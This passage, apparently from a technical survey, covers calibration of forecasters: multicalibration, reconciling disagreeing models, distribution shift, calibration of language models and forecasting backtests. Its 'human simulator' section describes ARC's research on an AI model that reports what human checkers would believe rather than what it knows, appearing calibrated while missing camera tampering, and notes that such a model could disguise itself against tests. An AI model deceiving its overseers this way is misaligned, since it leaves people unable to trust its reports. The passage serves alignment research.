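| All days given 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.195 |

The second correction is necessary only because the first moves the rising summer days to 0.1. That leaves the falling summer days alone at 0.3, with no opposite error to offset theirs. After the fourth correction, both groups pass. Falling days still get 0.6 in both seasons, although it rains on 50% of them in summer and 70% in winter, because neither group contains falling days from only one season. Adding summer days to the list of groups would separate the summer falling days from the winter ones.

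The result also depends on the order of the corrections. If the algorithm corrects the rising winter days second, it can then reach the full forecaster, which scores 0.19. The barometer forecaster, which scores 0.20, also passes for both groups. So several forecasters can be acceptable for the same list of groups, some better informed than others.

Developers can also make an existing model multicalibrated. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this barely reduces its accuracy, and that if the corrections change its forecasts a lot, the accuracy improves. But each answer the algorithm gets from the sample influences which cases it checks next, so it can start to fit chance patterns in the data. In the published version, the algorithm submits its current forecast as a guess and learns the frequency only if the guess is clearly wrong, and the answers include some random noise. This limits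 how much it can learn about individual cases.

### Forecasts that pass every listed test

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) expresses this goal as passing a specified set of tests. As in the calibration test by Widmann and colleagues, the evaluator draws a simulated outcome for each case from the forecast for that case. Each test takes a case with either its real or its simulated outcome and outputs yes or no. The forecaster is outcome indistinguishable if, for every test in the set, the probability of a yes is almost the same for real and simulated outcomes.

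The forecaster that the algorithm produced passes if the tests use only the barometer, but fails if they can also use the season. A test that returns yes when it rains on a day with a rising barometer does so on 10% of all days, whether the rain is real or simulated. A test that returns yes when it rains on a summer day with a falling barometer does so on 15% of all days when the rain is simulated, but only 12.5% when it is real.

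Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board checking a program that predicts five-year survival, and they distinguish four levels of access.

| What the board can see | Equivalent condition |
|---|---|
| Patients and outcomes | Multiaccuracy |
| The forecasts for these patients as well | Multicalibration |
| The program's answers about any patient the board chooses | Stronger than multicalibration |
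| The program's code | Stronger still |

The equivalence holds in both directions, for closely related lists of groups and tests. A forecaster can pass the tests at the first two levels without being much more complex than they are, however complicated the world is. Dwork and colleagues prove, under plausible assumptions, that this is not true at the top two levels. They take this as scientific support for letting auditors of the risk scores used in courts query the scoring program, rather than see only its past predictions.

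Outcome indistinguishability does not require individual probabilities to exist. It may already be determined which half of a group will survive, even though no feasible computation can tell the survivors from the others. A forecast of 50% for everyone would then be the best available, and no feasible test could refute it. Such a forecast is justified by the tests it has passed, so the choice of tests limits how informative it is.

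### When two forecasters disagree

Several forecasters can pass the same tests and still give one person very different probabilities. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, turn the earlier observation, that two forecasters who often disagree cannot both be right, into a procedure with a guarantee. Suppose two forecasters differ by more than ε on a share α of cases. Divide these cases by which forecaster gives the higher probability. The larger part contains at least α/2 of all cases, and there the two average forecasts differ by more than ε. The frequency of the event cannot be within ε/2 of both averages, so at least one forecaster is off by ε/2 or more. Shifting its forecasts by the error lowers its Brier score by at least

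(α/2)(ε/2)² = αε²/8

The forecasters then compare their forecasts again. Their two scores add up to at most 2, so after at most 16/(αε²) corrections their forecasts differ by more than ε on less than a fraction α of cases.

The season and barometer forecasters can try this with a tolerance of 0.15. On rising winter days, the season forecaster's 50% is further from the true 30% than the barometer forecaster's 20%, so the season forecaster moves to 30%. On falling summer days, it moves from 30% to the true 50%. In both seasons, it now gives 30% on rising days and 50% on falling days, while the barometer forecaster gives 20% and 60%. These forecasts differ by 0.1, which is within the tolerance, so the two forecasters stop. The season forecaster's Brier score has fallen from 0.23 to 0.21.

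If they then lowered the tolerance to 0.05, two more corrections would make the season forecaster's predictions identical to the barometer forecaster's, and both would be wrong by 0.1 on every kind of day. Roth and colleagues stress that their procedure guarantees agreement but not truth, although each correction brings a forecaster closer to the truth on average. The procedure also requires both sides to accept the same data, or the same way of sampling it.

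This result seems to conflict with the finding that equally accurate neural networks often disagree about the same person. Roth and colleagues explain that developers usually look for the best model of a fixed type, and several can tie. Two tied models that disagree widely can always be combined into a better one, but it may not be of that type.

The philosopher Konstantin Genin raised an objection that Roth and colleagues retell using a man called Kasey. The two models now agree about 99% of people, but Kasey is in the other 1%, so the agreement about everyone else doesn't help him. Roth and colleagues accept that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. Since there are few people like him, they suggest that an institution could send these cases to a panel of experts, or use whichever forecast favours the person.

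### How much data it takes

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) determines how much data multicalibration needs, up to logarithmic factors. It defines the error as the largest ECE of any group. Reducing this error to ε takes a number of cases that grows like 1/ε³, compared with about 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 takes a million cases instead of 10,000. With the original algorithm's guarantee, converted to this measure, the number of cases grows like 1/ε⁷.

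A forecaster who always predicts the overall frequency satisfies ordinary calibration. Multicalibration can rule out such shortcuts. The proof constructs about 1/ε inputs and a fairly small list of groups for which any multicalibrated forecaster must be nearly right at almost every input. Estimating one frequency to within ε takes about 1/ε² cases, so estimating one for each input takes about 1/ε³.

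If the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks, 1/ε² is enough. With k groups, there are at most 2ᵏ combinations of memberships, and a forecaster can announce the frequency for each combination. By the calibration lemma, these forecasts are calibrated on every group. This method is practical for five groups, which have at most 32 combinations, but not for 30, which can have over a billion.

When there are too many groups to list, an algorithm can search for miscalibrated ones with a standard learning program. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, shows that this takes about d/ε³ cases, where d measures how rich the collection of groups is. With unlimited computing power, about 1/ε³ + d/ε² would be enough. If ε is 0.1 and d is 100, the learning program needs roughly 100,000 cases and the unlimited method 11,000, again ignoring constants. For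 forecasts of properties more complex than an average, *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) finds rates of 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁵ in its examples.

Okoroafor also finds that for some collections of groups, a learner can efficiently produce a multicalibrated forecaster, but even approximating the multicalibration error of somebody else's forecaster is NP-hard. A regulator may therefore be unable to verify that a forecaster is multicalibrated, even when its developer could have made it so.

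### Does ordinary training already do this?

The earlier argument that training tends to calibrate a model applies to groups too, because every correction that multicalibration requires lowers the squared error. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) cites a 2023 theorem that minimising the loss over neural networks of a certain size yields multicalibration on groups that smaller networks can define. The theorem concerns the loss in the whole population, which training on a limited sample may not minimise. In the paper's experiments, a separate correction after training reliably restored multicalibration.

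A separate correction also uses data that could have trained the model. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites tests in which ordinary calibration methods, such as isotonic regression, sometimes gave better multicalibration than holding back part of the data for a multicalibration step, and it asks whether that step is worthwhile. The answer probably depends on how much data there is and how well the first model fits the groups, so developers have to measure the error on those groups before deciding.

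### Who chooses the groups?

All of these guarantees require someone to list the groups. Zhao and colleagues object that developers may not know which groups matter, or may lack the data to identify them, for instance because of privacy rules.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues answer the first part of this objection by specifying a class of computations instead of a list of groups. For example, developers could require calibration on every sufficiently large group that some combination of four recorded attributes picks out. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 63 million combinations, including many that nobody would have thought to name. They limit the requirement to a stated class because an auditor who has seen the outcomes can always find some people who did better than forecast, and those people may simply have been lucky. A forecaster should be judged only on groups that someone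 could have identified from the data beforehand.

The second part of the objection remains. If a lender records only which community people belong to, it can still give everyone in a community the same forecast and be multicalibrated. Multicalibration also reduces the reference class problem but does not eliminate it. Alfred, the Canadian boy scout at the rodeo, belongs to three classes with different frequencies. If all three are large enough to check, a multicalibrated forecaster does not have to choose between them, because its forecasts must fit the spectators, the scouts and the Canadians at once. But Alfred is the only Canadian scout, so many different forecasts for him would be compatible with all three.

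## When new inputs differ from the tested ones

A calibration record describes only the cases in it, and the guarantees in the last two sections cover new cases only if they come from the same source. Often they do not, as when a hospital begins to treat older patients or people ask a language model about subjects its developers never tested it on. Statisticians call this distribution shift. Some shifts change only how common each input is, while others change how often the event occurs at a given input, and the two kinds need different corrections.

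### A new mix of inputs

In the invented climate, the season forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on every summer day. It rains on 10% of summer days with a rising barometer and on 50% of those with a falling one. The two kinds of day are equally common, so the forecast is calibrated.

Now suppose that days with a falling barometer become four times as common as days with a rising one. Of 100 summer days, 20 have a rising barometer, and 2 of these are wet. The other 80 have a falling barometer, and 40 of these are wet. It now rains on 42% of the days with a 30% forecast, although the chance of rain for each barometer reading has not changed. The full forecaster is calibrated at each input, so its forecasts of 10% and 50% remain correct however often each kind of day occurs.

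The barometer forecaster, which gives 20% on rising days and 60% on falling ones, also stays calibrated if falling days become more common equally in both seasons. It loses calibration if summer days become four times as common as winter days, because it then rains on only 14% of rising days. The season forecaster would stay calibrated after that change. In general, a calibrated forecaster stays calibrated when only the share of cases receiving each forecast changes, but it may not when the mix of cases within a forecast changes. If the event is equally frequent in all the cases that share a forecast, so that the grouping loss is zero, changing the mix cannot affect calibration.

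Whether only the mix of inputs has changed depends on what the forecaster records. In an earlier example, summer days with a rising barometer were half west-wind days without rain and half east-wind days with rain 20% of the time. If the east wind becomes four times as common as the west wind, it rains on 16% of these days instead of 10%. For a forecaster who records the wind, only the mix of inputs has changed, but for one who doesn't, the frequency of rain at the same input has changed. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that missing variables make changes in the frequency at the same input especially common in tabular data.

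### A new base rate

The base rate is the overall frequency of the event. Suppose a clinic's forecaster gives some patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and this is calibrated while half of all patients have it. Then the disease becomes rarer, and only 20% of patients have it. If the disease still produces the same symptoms as often as before, and healthy people have them as often as before, Bayes' rule gives the new probability. In its odds form, for a patient with evidence x, it is

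P(ill | x) / P(healthy | x) = [P(x | ill) / P(x | healthy)] × [P(ill) / P(healthy)]

A probability of 0.8 that a patient is ill means odds of 4 to 1. At a base rate of 0.5, the odds of illness before seeing the evidence are 1, so the evidence must be four times as common among the ill as among the healthy. When the base rate falls to 0.2, that ratio stays at 4, but the odds before seeing the evidence fall to 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. The new odds are 4 × 1/4 = 1, which is a probability of 0.5.

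The same change means that the odds of every forecast should be divided by four, so a forecast of 0.95 should become 0.83 and one of 0.2 should become 0.06. Earlier calibration at each input doesn't prevent these errors, because the frequency at every input has changed unless it was 0 or 1. But the patients' ranking by risk stays the same, and anyone who knows the new base rate can correct all the forecasts.

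The inputs alone may not show which kind of change has happened. Suppose 40% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones have a symptom, and the share of the clinic's patients with the symptom falls from 25% to 16%. Two explanations fit this drop equally well.

| | Before | If only the mix changed | If only the base rate changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the symptom | 25% | 16% | 16% |
| Ill, among those with the symptom | 80% | 80% | 50% |
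| Ill, among those without it | 40% | 40% | 14% |
| Ill, among all patients | 50% | 46% | 20% |

The clinic should keep its forecasts if only the mix of patients has changed, and lower them all if the base rate has fallen. It could find out which has happened by following some new patients until their diagnoses are known. Among 50 of them, it would expect about 23 to be ill in the first case and about 10 in the second.

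### Preparing for many mixes at once

If a forecaster's users know the new mix of inputs, they can reweight the old cases to match it. In the summer example, each recorded rising day would count as 0.4 of a day and each falling day as 1.6, and the weighted frequency of rain would be 42%. The usual method, propensity score weighting, estimates such weights by comparing inputs from the old population with inputs from the new one. Users have to estimate new weights for every new population.

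Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, show that calibration on a rich set of groups can do much of this work in advance. Let w(x) be how many times as common input x is in the new population as in the old one. If the frequency at each input stays the same, the average error in the new population is

E[w(X)(Y − f(X))]

where the average runs over the old population. Each new mix therefore corresponds to a way of weighting the old cases. If a forecaster's weighted errors average nearly zero for every weighting on some list, its average forecast will be nearly right in every population that one of those weightings describes. Kim and colleagues call such a forecaster universally adaptable.

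If the forecasts have the right average on rising days and on falling days separately, they have the right average for any mixture of the two, so the list need not contain every mixture. The season forecaster fails this test before the weather changes, and a multicalibration algorithm would find its errors in the old data.

Multiaccuracy, which requires only the right average in each group, is enough for this result. Keeping a forecaster calibrated at each value of its forecast requires weights that can also depend on the forecast, as in multicalibration. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves that multicalibration also carries over to the new population, with an error that depends on how well the listed weightings fit the change.

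Kim and colleagues tested the idea on two American health surveys. In the first, with 20,050 adults, 27.7% died within 15 years. In the second, with 19,738, 17.6% did, partly because the first had about twice the share of people aged 75 or over. The first survey's death rate would therefore overestimate the second's by 10.1 percentage points. A random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained on the first survey estimated the second's death rate with an error of 1.1 points, and making it multicalibrated on the first survey reduced the error to 0.5. Propensity weighting, which also used the inputs of the second survey, had an error of 2.4 points.

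The correction reduced the random forest's error from 6.0 points to 1.8 among people aged 18 to 24, of whom 2.2% died, but increased it from 0.5 points to 2.2 among those aged 75 or over. These are errors in a group's average, so they don't measure how good the forecasts were for individuals.

The protection also depends on choosing weightings that fit the change. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues estimated voting rates while artificially exaggerating the differences between two sets of survey respondents. A forecaster they had corrected using decision trees did well when the change followed a decision tree, but made considerable errors when the change followed a logistic curve. No weighting of old cases can represent inputs that never occurred among them. For example, a record with no summer days with a falling barometer cannot show how often rain falls on such days.

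Universal adaptability doesn't cover a change in the frequency at each input either. When the disease became rarer, the correct weights were 0.4 for each ill patient and 1.6 for each healthy one, so they depended on the outcome. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* extends multicalibration to groups defined by inputs and outcomes together. It proves that this extended multicalibration is equivalent to invariance, which means roughly that a forecast has the same meaning in every population considered. Invariance is hard to achieve in the clinic, because a forecast of 80% can't be right at both base rates, and only a forecaster who was always certain and always correct would be calibrated at both. Without such a forecaster, the clinic needs some information about the new base rate.

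### From next tokens to whole answers

Language models are a hard case because their inputs are nearly always new, and nobody can specify how to weight a set of trivia questions so that it represents legal ones. Researchers therefore have to test whether calibration on one kind of question carries over to another.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. It has next-token calibration if, for example, tokens it gives a 30% probability come next 30% of the time. Developers first train a base model to predict text under a logarithmic penalty, which is a proper scoring rule, and base models typically end up calibrated in this sense. In a multiple-choice test, the whole answer is a single token such as "B", and Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on such tests in 2022.

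A model can word the same answer to an open question in several ways, so the probability of a token is not the probability of an answer. Asked for the capital of France, it might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning, often using another language model. They treated the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence in that answer. If a model is semantically calibrated, then on questions where the most common answer has a 70% share, for example, that answer is correct 70% of the time.

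More than 650 evaluations covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence, and larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones. This held even on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that its makers chose because they were hard for earlier models. Each prompt included five example questions with answers, which may have helped by indicating what kind of question would follow.

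Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with the earlier argument that a model is calibrated when no relabelling of its forecasts would lower its loss, which they extend to whole answers. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a 70% probability on some questions, but that answer is correct on only 60% of them. Making every wording of that answer slightly less likely on those questions would lower the model's loss, so training should already have made this adjustment if it is easy to learn.

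The adjustment has to begin with the first token, before the model has produced an answer. It is therefore easy to learn only if the model can predict from the question alone how its responses will divide among the possible answers. The prediction must be correct about the model's own responses but need not be correct about the world. This part of the explanation has been only partly proved, but it predicts where calibration should break down.

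Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, should disrupt calibration on hard problems because the answer depends on steps the model has not yet taken. In the experiments, base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on mathematics. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the 50 responses was much lower than its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small additions to several models to predict the distribution of the model's own answers. The models for which this was easiest were also the best calibrated.

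Further training can break calibration too. Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by rewarding responses that people prefer or that are correct, and these rewards aren't necessarily proper scoring rules. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and one trained to imitate example responses were fairly well calibrated, but one trained further on preferences between responses was significantly miscalibrated.

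The explanation also requires that the questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model trained on human writing may give a popular answer a high probability because popular answers are usually right, but the questions in this dataset were chosen because their popular answers are wrong.

### Training a model to state its confidence

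Another approach is to train a model to state a probability that its answer is correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with a method called RLCR. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. RLCR subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states q, the expected reward is

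p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is correct, and this maximum increases with p. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability. If the reward used only the squared error, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0%.

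Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model could not always find the answer. They then tested it on six other datasets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. In a separate experiment, they trained on mathematics and tested on five other datasets. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

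| Training | HotpotQA | Six other datasets | Mathematics | Five other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Training with RLCR on HotpotQA roughly halved the base model's calibration error on unfamiliar datasets, while training with the ordinary reward increased it. But the error after RLCR was still seven times as large on those datasets as on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error is often high outside the training domain, and that the model may still state high confidence in several contradictory answers.

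Later methods have improved on this. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) introduces CREDO, which reads confidence directly from the model instead of asking it to write a number. RLCR matched CREDO's calibration error on code when both had trained on code, but not when the domain changed between code and mathematics. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trains a separate companion to estimate confidence, and its lead over rival methods grew when it moved from mathematics to factual questions. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. On unfamiliar science and trivia questions, it had a lower calibration error than the best method that gives a single confidence, though its calibration curves still departed from the diagonal.

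Other attempts worked only in some cases. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of confidence in a model's internal activity. The signs it found transferred between datasets that required similar reasoning, but not reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) fitted corrections on one set of mathematics problems and applied them to another. Corrections fitted on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, improved calibration on the harder GSMHard, but corrections fitted on GSMHard generally made calibration on GSM8K worse. The difference in success rates could explain this, since a correction that suits hard problems may be too pessimistic for easy ones.

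A medical experiment shows the effect of different success rates more clearly. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) train a model to estimate, before it answers, how likely it is to be right given the evidence so far. One of their datasets contains real emergency admissions, where the model chooses among four abdominal diseases. The other contains exam questions, where the model has to come up with the diagnosis on its own and succeeds much less often. The table shows the results of training a 9-billion-parameter model on one dataset and testing it on the other. The ranking score is roughly the probability that the model gives higher confidence to a case it gets right than to one it gets wrong.

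| Test | Measure | Before training | Trained on the other dataset | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Brier score | 0.268 | 0.189 | 0.107 |
| Exam questions | Ranking score | 0.746 | 0.779 | 0.815 |
| Hospital cases | Brier score | 0.124 | 0.167 | 0.098 |
| Hospital cases | Ranking score | 0.689 | 0.746 | 0.819 |

Training on either dataset improved ranking on the other. But the model trained on hospital cases was still overconfident on the exam, and the one trained on the exam was so underconfident on hospital cases that its Brier score was worse than before training. A change in base rate would produce this pattern, and adjusting the odds to the new success rate might correct much of the error. It would not correct all of it, because the adjustment leaves the ranking unchanged, and the transferred models also ranked cases less well than models trained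 on the dataset used for testing.

Variety in the training cases helps. Li and colleagues trained their model on several versions of each case, each with different parts of the evidence, such as the patient's history with or without the scans. Its Brier score across all versions of the hospital cases was 0.098. When they trained it only on complete files, for the same number of steps, the score was worse, at 0.130.

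The problem also occurs with images. *RoboJev* (2026) describes a model that judges from images whether a robot has completed its task. The model's ECE rose from 0.032 on one type of robot arm to 0.148 in unfamiliar settings, where its probabilities were often too low. The paper recommends collecting some labelled cases in a new setting before choosing a threshold for it.

### Testing on later events

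Questions about events that happen after training ends provide another test. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated about 52,000 questions from news articles published up to April 2025, each with a short answer such as a name or a place, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them. They then tested the model on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, drawn from different news outlets. Training improved its calibration on these later events, and its combined score for accuracy and calibration beat that of a 120-billion-parameter model. Calibration also improved on SimpleQA and two sets of exam-style questions, none of which involve forecasting.

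Chandak and colleagues found that the RLCR reward gives a model little incentive to look for answers that are unlikely to be correct. If an answer has a 10% chance of being correct, its expected reward is at most 0.1², or 0.01. With this reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a second reward for correctness raises the expected reward for a 10% answer to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

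*Future-as-Label* (2026) also trained a model on the outcomes of past events. The model became better calibrated than a much larger one, both on 500 questions made by a similar automatic process and on 293 from the forecasting site Metaculus. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), training a model to search for information before forecasting reduced its ECE from 0.099 to 0.065 when it could see the market price, and from 0.170 to 0.103 when it had neither the price nor a search tool. The paper's main test set has 265 questions. With that many forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance, so the 0.065 may be mostly noise.

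Most such tests are backtests, in which researchers ask about events that have already happened but whose outcomes should not be available to the model. Paleka and colleagues show how the answers can leak. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If that question appears in a 2025 backtest, the answer must be no, because a yes could not have been known until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, were easy for this kind of reason. Search results can also leak later information, even when they are restricted by date. A search for "Wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic.

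Backtests can also use a different mix of questions than forecasters get in practice. News reports mostly cover things that happened, so questions made from them are rarely about events that, as expected, didn't happen. If a company closes early in the year, later articles won't mention its autumn revenue, though someone could reasonably have asked a forecaster about it beforehand. A model may therefore be calibrated on questions made from the news but not on the questions its users ask.

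Chandak and colleagues guarded against leaks by searching fixed monthly archives instead of the live web and by using no article from the last month before a question's resolution date. But their test questions come from the news, and they kept only those that another model could answer with a search tool. The 302 events also fall within four months, so many may share causes, as the flips after the hidden coin did.

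*FutureWorld* (2026) trains a model on live questions and rewards it once the real outcomes are known. The model's accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved over eight days of training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, notes that one model trained on tens of thousands of news-based questions has not yet been tested in a tournament against expert forecasters or in trading with real money.

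## Statements whose truth is never observed

Some statements are never resolved, so their probabilities can't be scored the way an election forecast can. Nobody may ever confirm whether the sender of a misleading email meant to mislead, and no single experiment settles whether a scientific theory is true. People and language models still act on the probabilities they give such statements. Without observed outcomes there is no frequency to count, so any support from calibration has to come from other statements whose truth has been checked.

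### Extending the record

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 80% to each of 1,000 statements. People check 400 of them and find that 320, or 80%, are true. Nobody will ever check the other 600. The counts alone don't determine how many of those are true, so the share of true statements among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 32%, if all 600 are false, to 92%, if all 600 are true.

The forecaster's record on observed statements arguably extends to the unobserved ones because one method produced all 1,000 probabilities. Ramsey judged a habit by how often it leads to truth in all the cases where it operates, including, in his example, yellow toadstools that nobody will ever eat. The statements also share a language, so a forecaster who understands "she paid" and "she said she would pay" has learned much of what it needs to understand "she intended to pay".

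To make the assumption behind this argument exact, let Y be 1 if a statement is true, f the forecast, and C a label that is 1 if someone checks the statement and 0 if nobody does. The assumption is

E[Y | f = p, C = 0] = E[Y | f = p, C = 1]

In words, among statements with the same forecast, the unchecked ones are true as often as the checked ones. If the forecaster is calibrated on the checked statements, the right side equals p, and the forecaster is also calibrated on the unchecked ones. Moving from checked to unchecked statements is a kind of distribution shift. The clinic could test for a shift by following 50 new patients until their diagnoses were known, but evaluators can't run such a test on statements whose truth they never observe.

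The assumption that checked and unchecked statements with the same probability are true equally often fails when a statement's truth affects whether anyone can check it. An insurer might give each of 1,000 claims a 20% probability of being dishonest. Documents settle the matter for 500 of them, and 100 of those turn out to be dishonest, so the insurer looks perfectly calibrated. But if 200 of the other 500 are dishonest because careful liars destroyed their documents, the frequency in that group is 40%, and the insurer will never observe it.

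### The human simulator

A forecaster can also pass every available check because it has learned to predict what the checkers believe. The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes an AI model that predicts what cameras will show. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model may have information about the tampering that isn't visible in the video. The problem is how to train it to report such facts.

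*Prizes for ELK proposals* distinguishes two things the training might produce. A direct translator converts the model's own picture of the world into terms humans understand. A human simulator translates only the observations and fills in the rest as a human who saw the same data would. The two agree wherever humans can work out the truth from the video. Suppose the simulator gives a 99% probability that the people are safe whenever the video looks good, and they are safe in 99% of such videos from intact cameras. If those are the only videos anyone can check, the simulator appears perfectly calibrated. But it also gives 99% for good-looking videos from tampered cameras, although the people might be safe in none of them.

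Extra tests may not show which of the two the training has produced. One strategy is to add tasks of predicting humans, which a human simulator should do well. ARC's *ELK prize results* objects that a disguised simulator could do badly on these tasks, so the scores don't distinguish the two.

### LawZero's Predictor

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, is developing a system called Scientist AI, which is supposed to make predictions without having goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the system's central component, the Predictor, which assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language. They argue mainly that it would be safe, but also that it would be accurate, even about unobservable matters such as people's intentions and beliefs.

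The design is meant to separate what is true from what people say. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the example of Ptolemy in *The Scientist AI*. The Sun does not revolve around the Earth, but Ptolemy wrote that it does, so the training data would record only that he wrote it. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, the Predictor would learn more about the people who make them, without necessarily giving the claims a high probability. Whenever a record reports that someone claimed x, a second component, the Explainer, must include "x is true" among the possible explanations. Training therefore adjusts the probability of x itself, even if no record states x as a fact.

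The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where P₀ is a prior over causal models of the world, Dₙ is a fixed set of n records, and x is the context of the question. The prior and the data together fix this number, whether or not anyone can observe y. Suppose the prior probability that an email's author meant to mislead is 0.1, and the email contains an error that deceivers make twice as often as honest writers. The prior odds are 1 to 9, so the posterior odds are 2 to 9 and the posterior is 2/11, or about 0.18. Nobody will observe the intention, yet the claim that the posterior lies below 0.2 is true as a matter of arithmetic, and the claim that it lies below 0.15 is false.

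Bengio and colleagues use such claims to extend accuracy to unobservable statements. If the Predictor's answers are known to be within 0.02 of the posterior, an answer of 0.17 means the posterior is below 0.2. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a realistic model of the world, so some uncertainty about it would remain.

An answer can be close to the posterior and still not match the frequencies. Suppose that 20% of the people who write such emails mean to mislead, twice the share in the prior. Among the emails with the error, the odds of deception are then 1/4 × 2, or 1 to 2, so a third of the writers are deceivers. A Predictor that matched its posterior exactly would predict 200 deceivers among 1,100 emails with the error, when there are about 367. Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior can be mistaken if the prior is bad, the data are insufficient or the set of models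 leaves out the truth. Calibration averaged over the prior still holds, but it does not help if our world is unlike the prior. Outcomes would gradually correct the prior if the forecasts were about rain, but intentions are never observed, so any correction has to come through their observable effects.

### Epistemic caution

Bengio and colleagues are especially concerned about answers that are more confident than the posterior justifies. Let Q be the Predictor's answer and choose a number ρ between 0 and 1. A question counts as a failure if

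- Q(y | x) > 1 − ρ/2 but Pₙ(y | x) < 1 − ρ, or
- Q(y | x) < ρ/2 but Pₙ(y | x) > ρ.

With ρ = 0.1, the Predictor fails if its answer is above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1. It is ρ-epistemically cautious if the share of failures among the questions it is asked in use goes to zero as training continues. It is epistemically cautious if this is true for every ρ.

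The proof that the Predictor will be cautious relies on Q and Pₙ differing by more than ρ/2 in every failure, so if such differences become vanishingly rare, failures do too. The paper assumes, but doesn't prove, that they become rare on the questions met in use. The training objective is supposed to have the exact posterior as its only minimum, which would determine the probabilities even of unobservable statements. But real training stops short of the minimum, and the remaining errors could be concentrated on questions about hidden intentions, where the data do least to correct them. The argument therefore still needs a version of the assumption about checked and unchecked statements, with errors now measured from the posterior.

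The paper supports this assumption with an argument about language. A claim is expressed in the same words when someone makes it and when the Predictor considers whether it is true. A single fact, such as a property of a chemical compound, can explain many reports by different authors in different languages. If the Predictor gave the statement a deviant meaning, that meaning would also have to fit all the paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements, so it would usually explain the data less simply. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a premise to test, for instance by checking whether probabilities stay the same when statements are translated.

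Their argument is most convincing when the facts affect reports through many independent routes. It is weaker for the tampered cameras, because "the video looks fine" explains what people say about the video at least as well as "the people are safe". They acknowledge that their design only partly solves ARC's problem.

Even a proof that a forecaster is epistemically cautious would not rule out other errors. The forecaster could still answer 0.5 when the posterior is 0.9, or give a false statement a high probability when the posterior is equally high.

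### Probabilities that must fit together

Evaluators can test some probabilities without knowing any outcomes, by checking whether they are coherent. Suppose a forecaster gives z, perhaps a statement about someone's intention, a probability of 0.6. It gives y a probability of 0.9 if z is true and 0.2 if z is false. By the law of total probability, its answer for y must be

P(y) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

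If the forecaster says 0.75 when asked about y directly, at least one of its four answers is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. The direct answer would be right, for example, if the true probability of z were about 0.79.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) bases a test for language models on de Finetti's version of the Dutch book theorem. For example, someone could charge a forecaster 0.75 for a ticket that pays 1 if y is true, then use bets on z and conditional bets on y to buy the same payment back for 0.62, gaining 0.13 whatever happens. If nobody ever learns whether z is true, nobody can settle the bets, but the guaranteed gain still measures how inconsistent the probabilities are.

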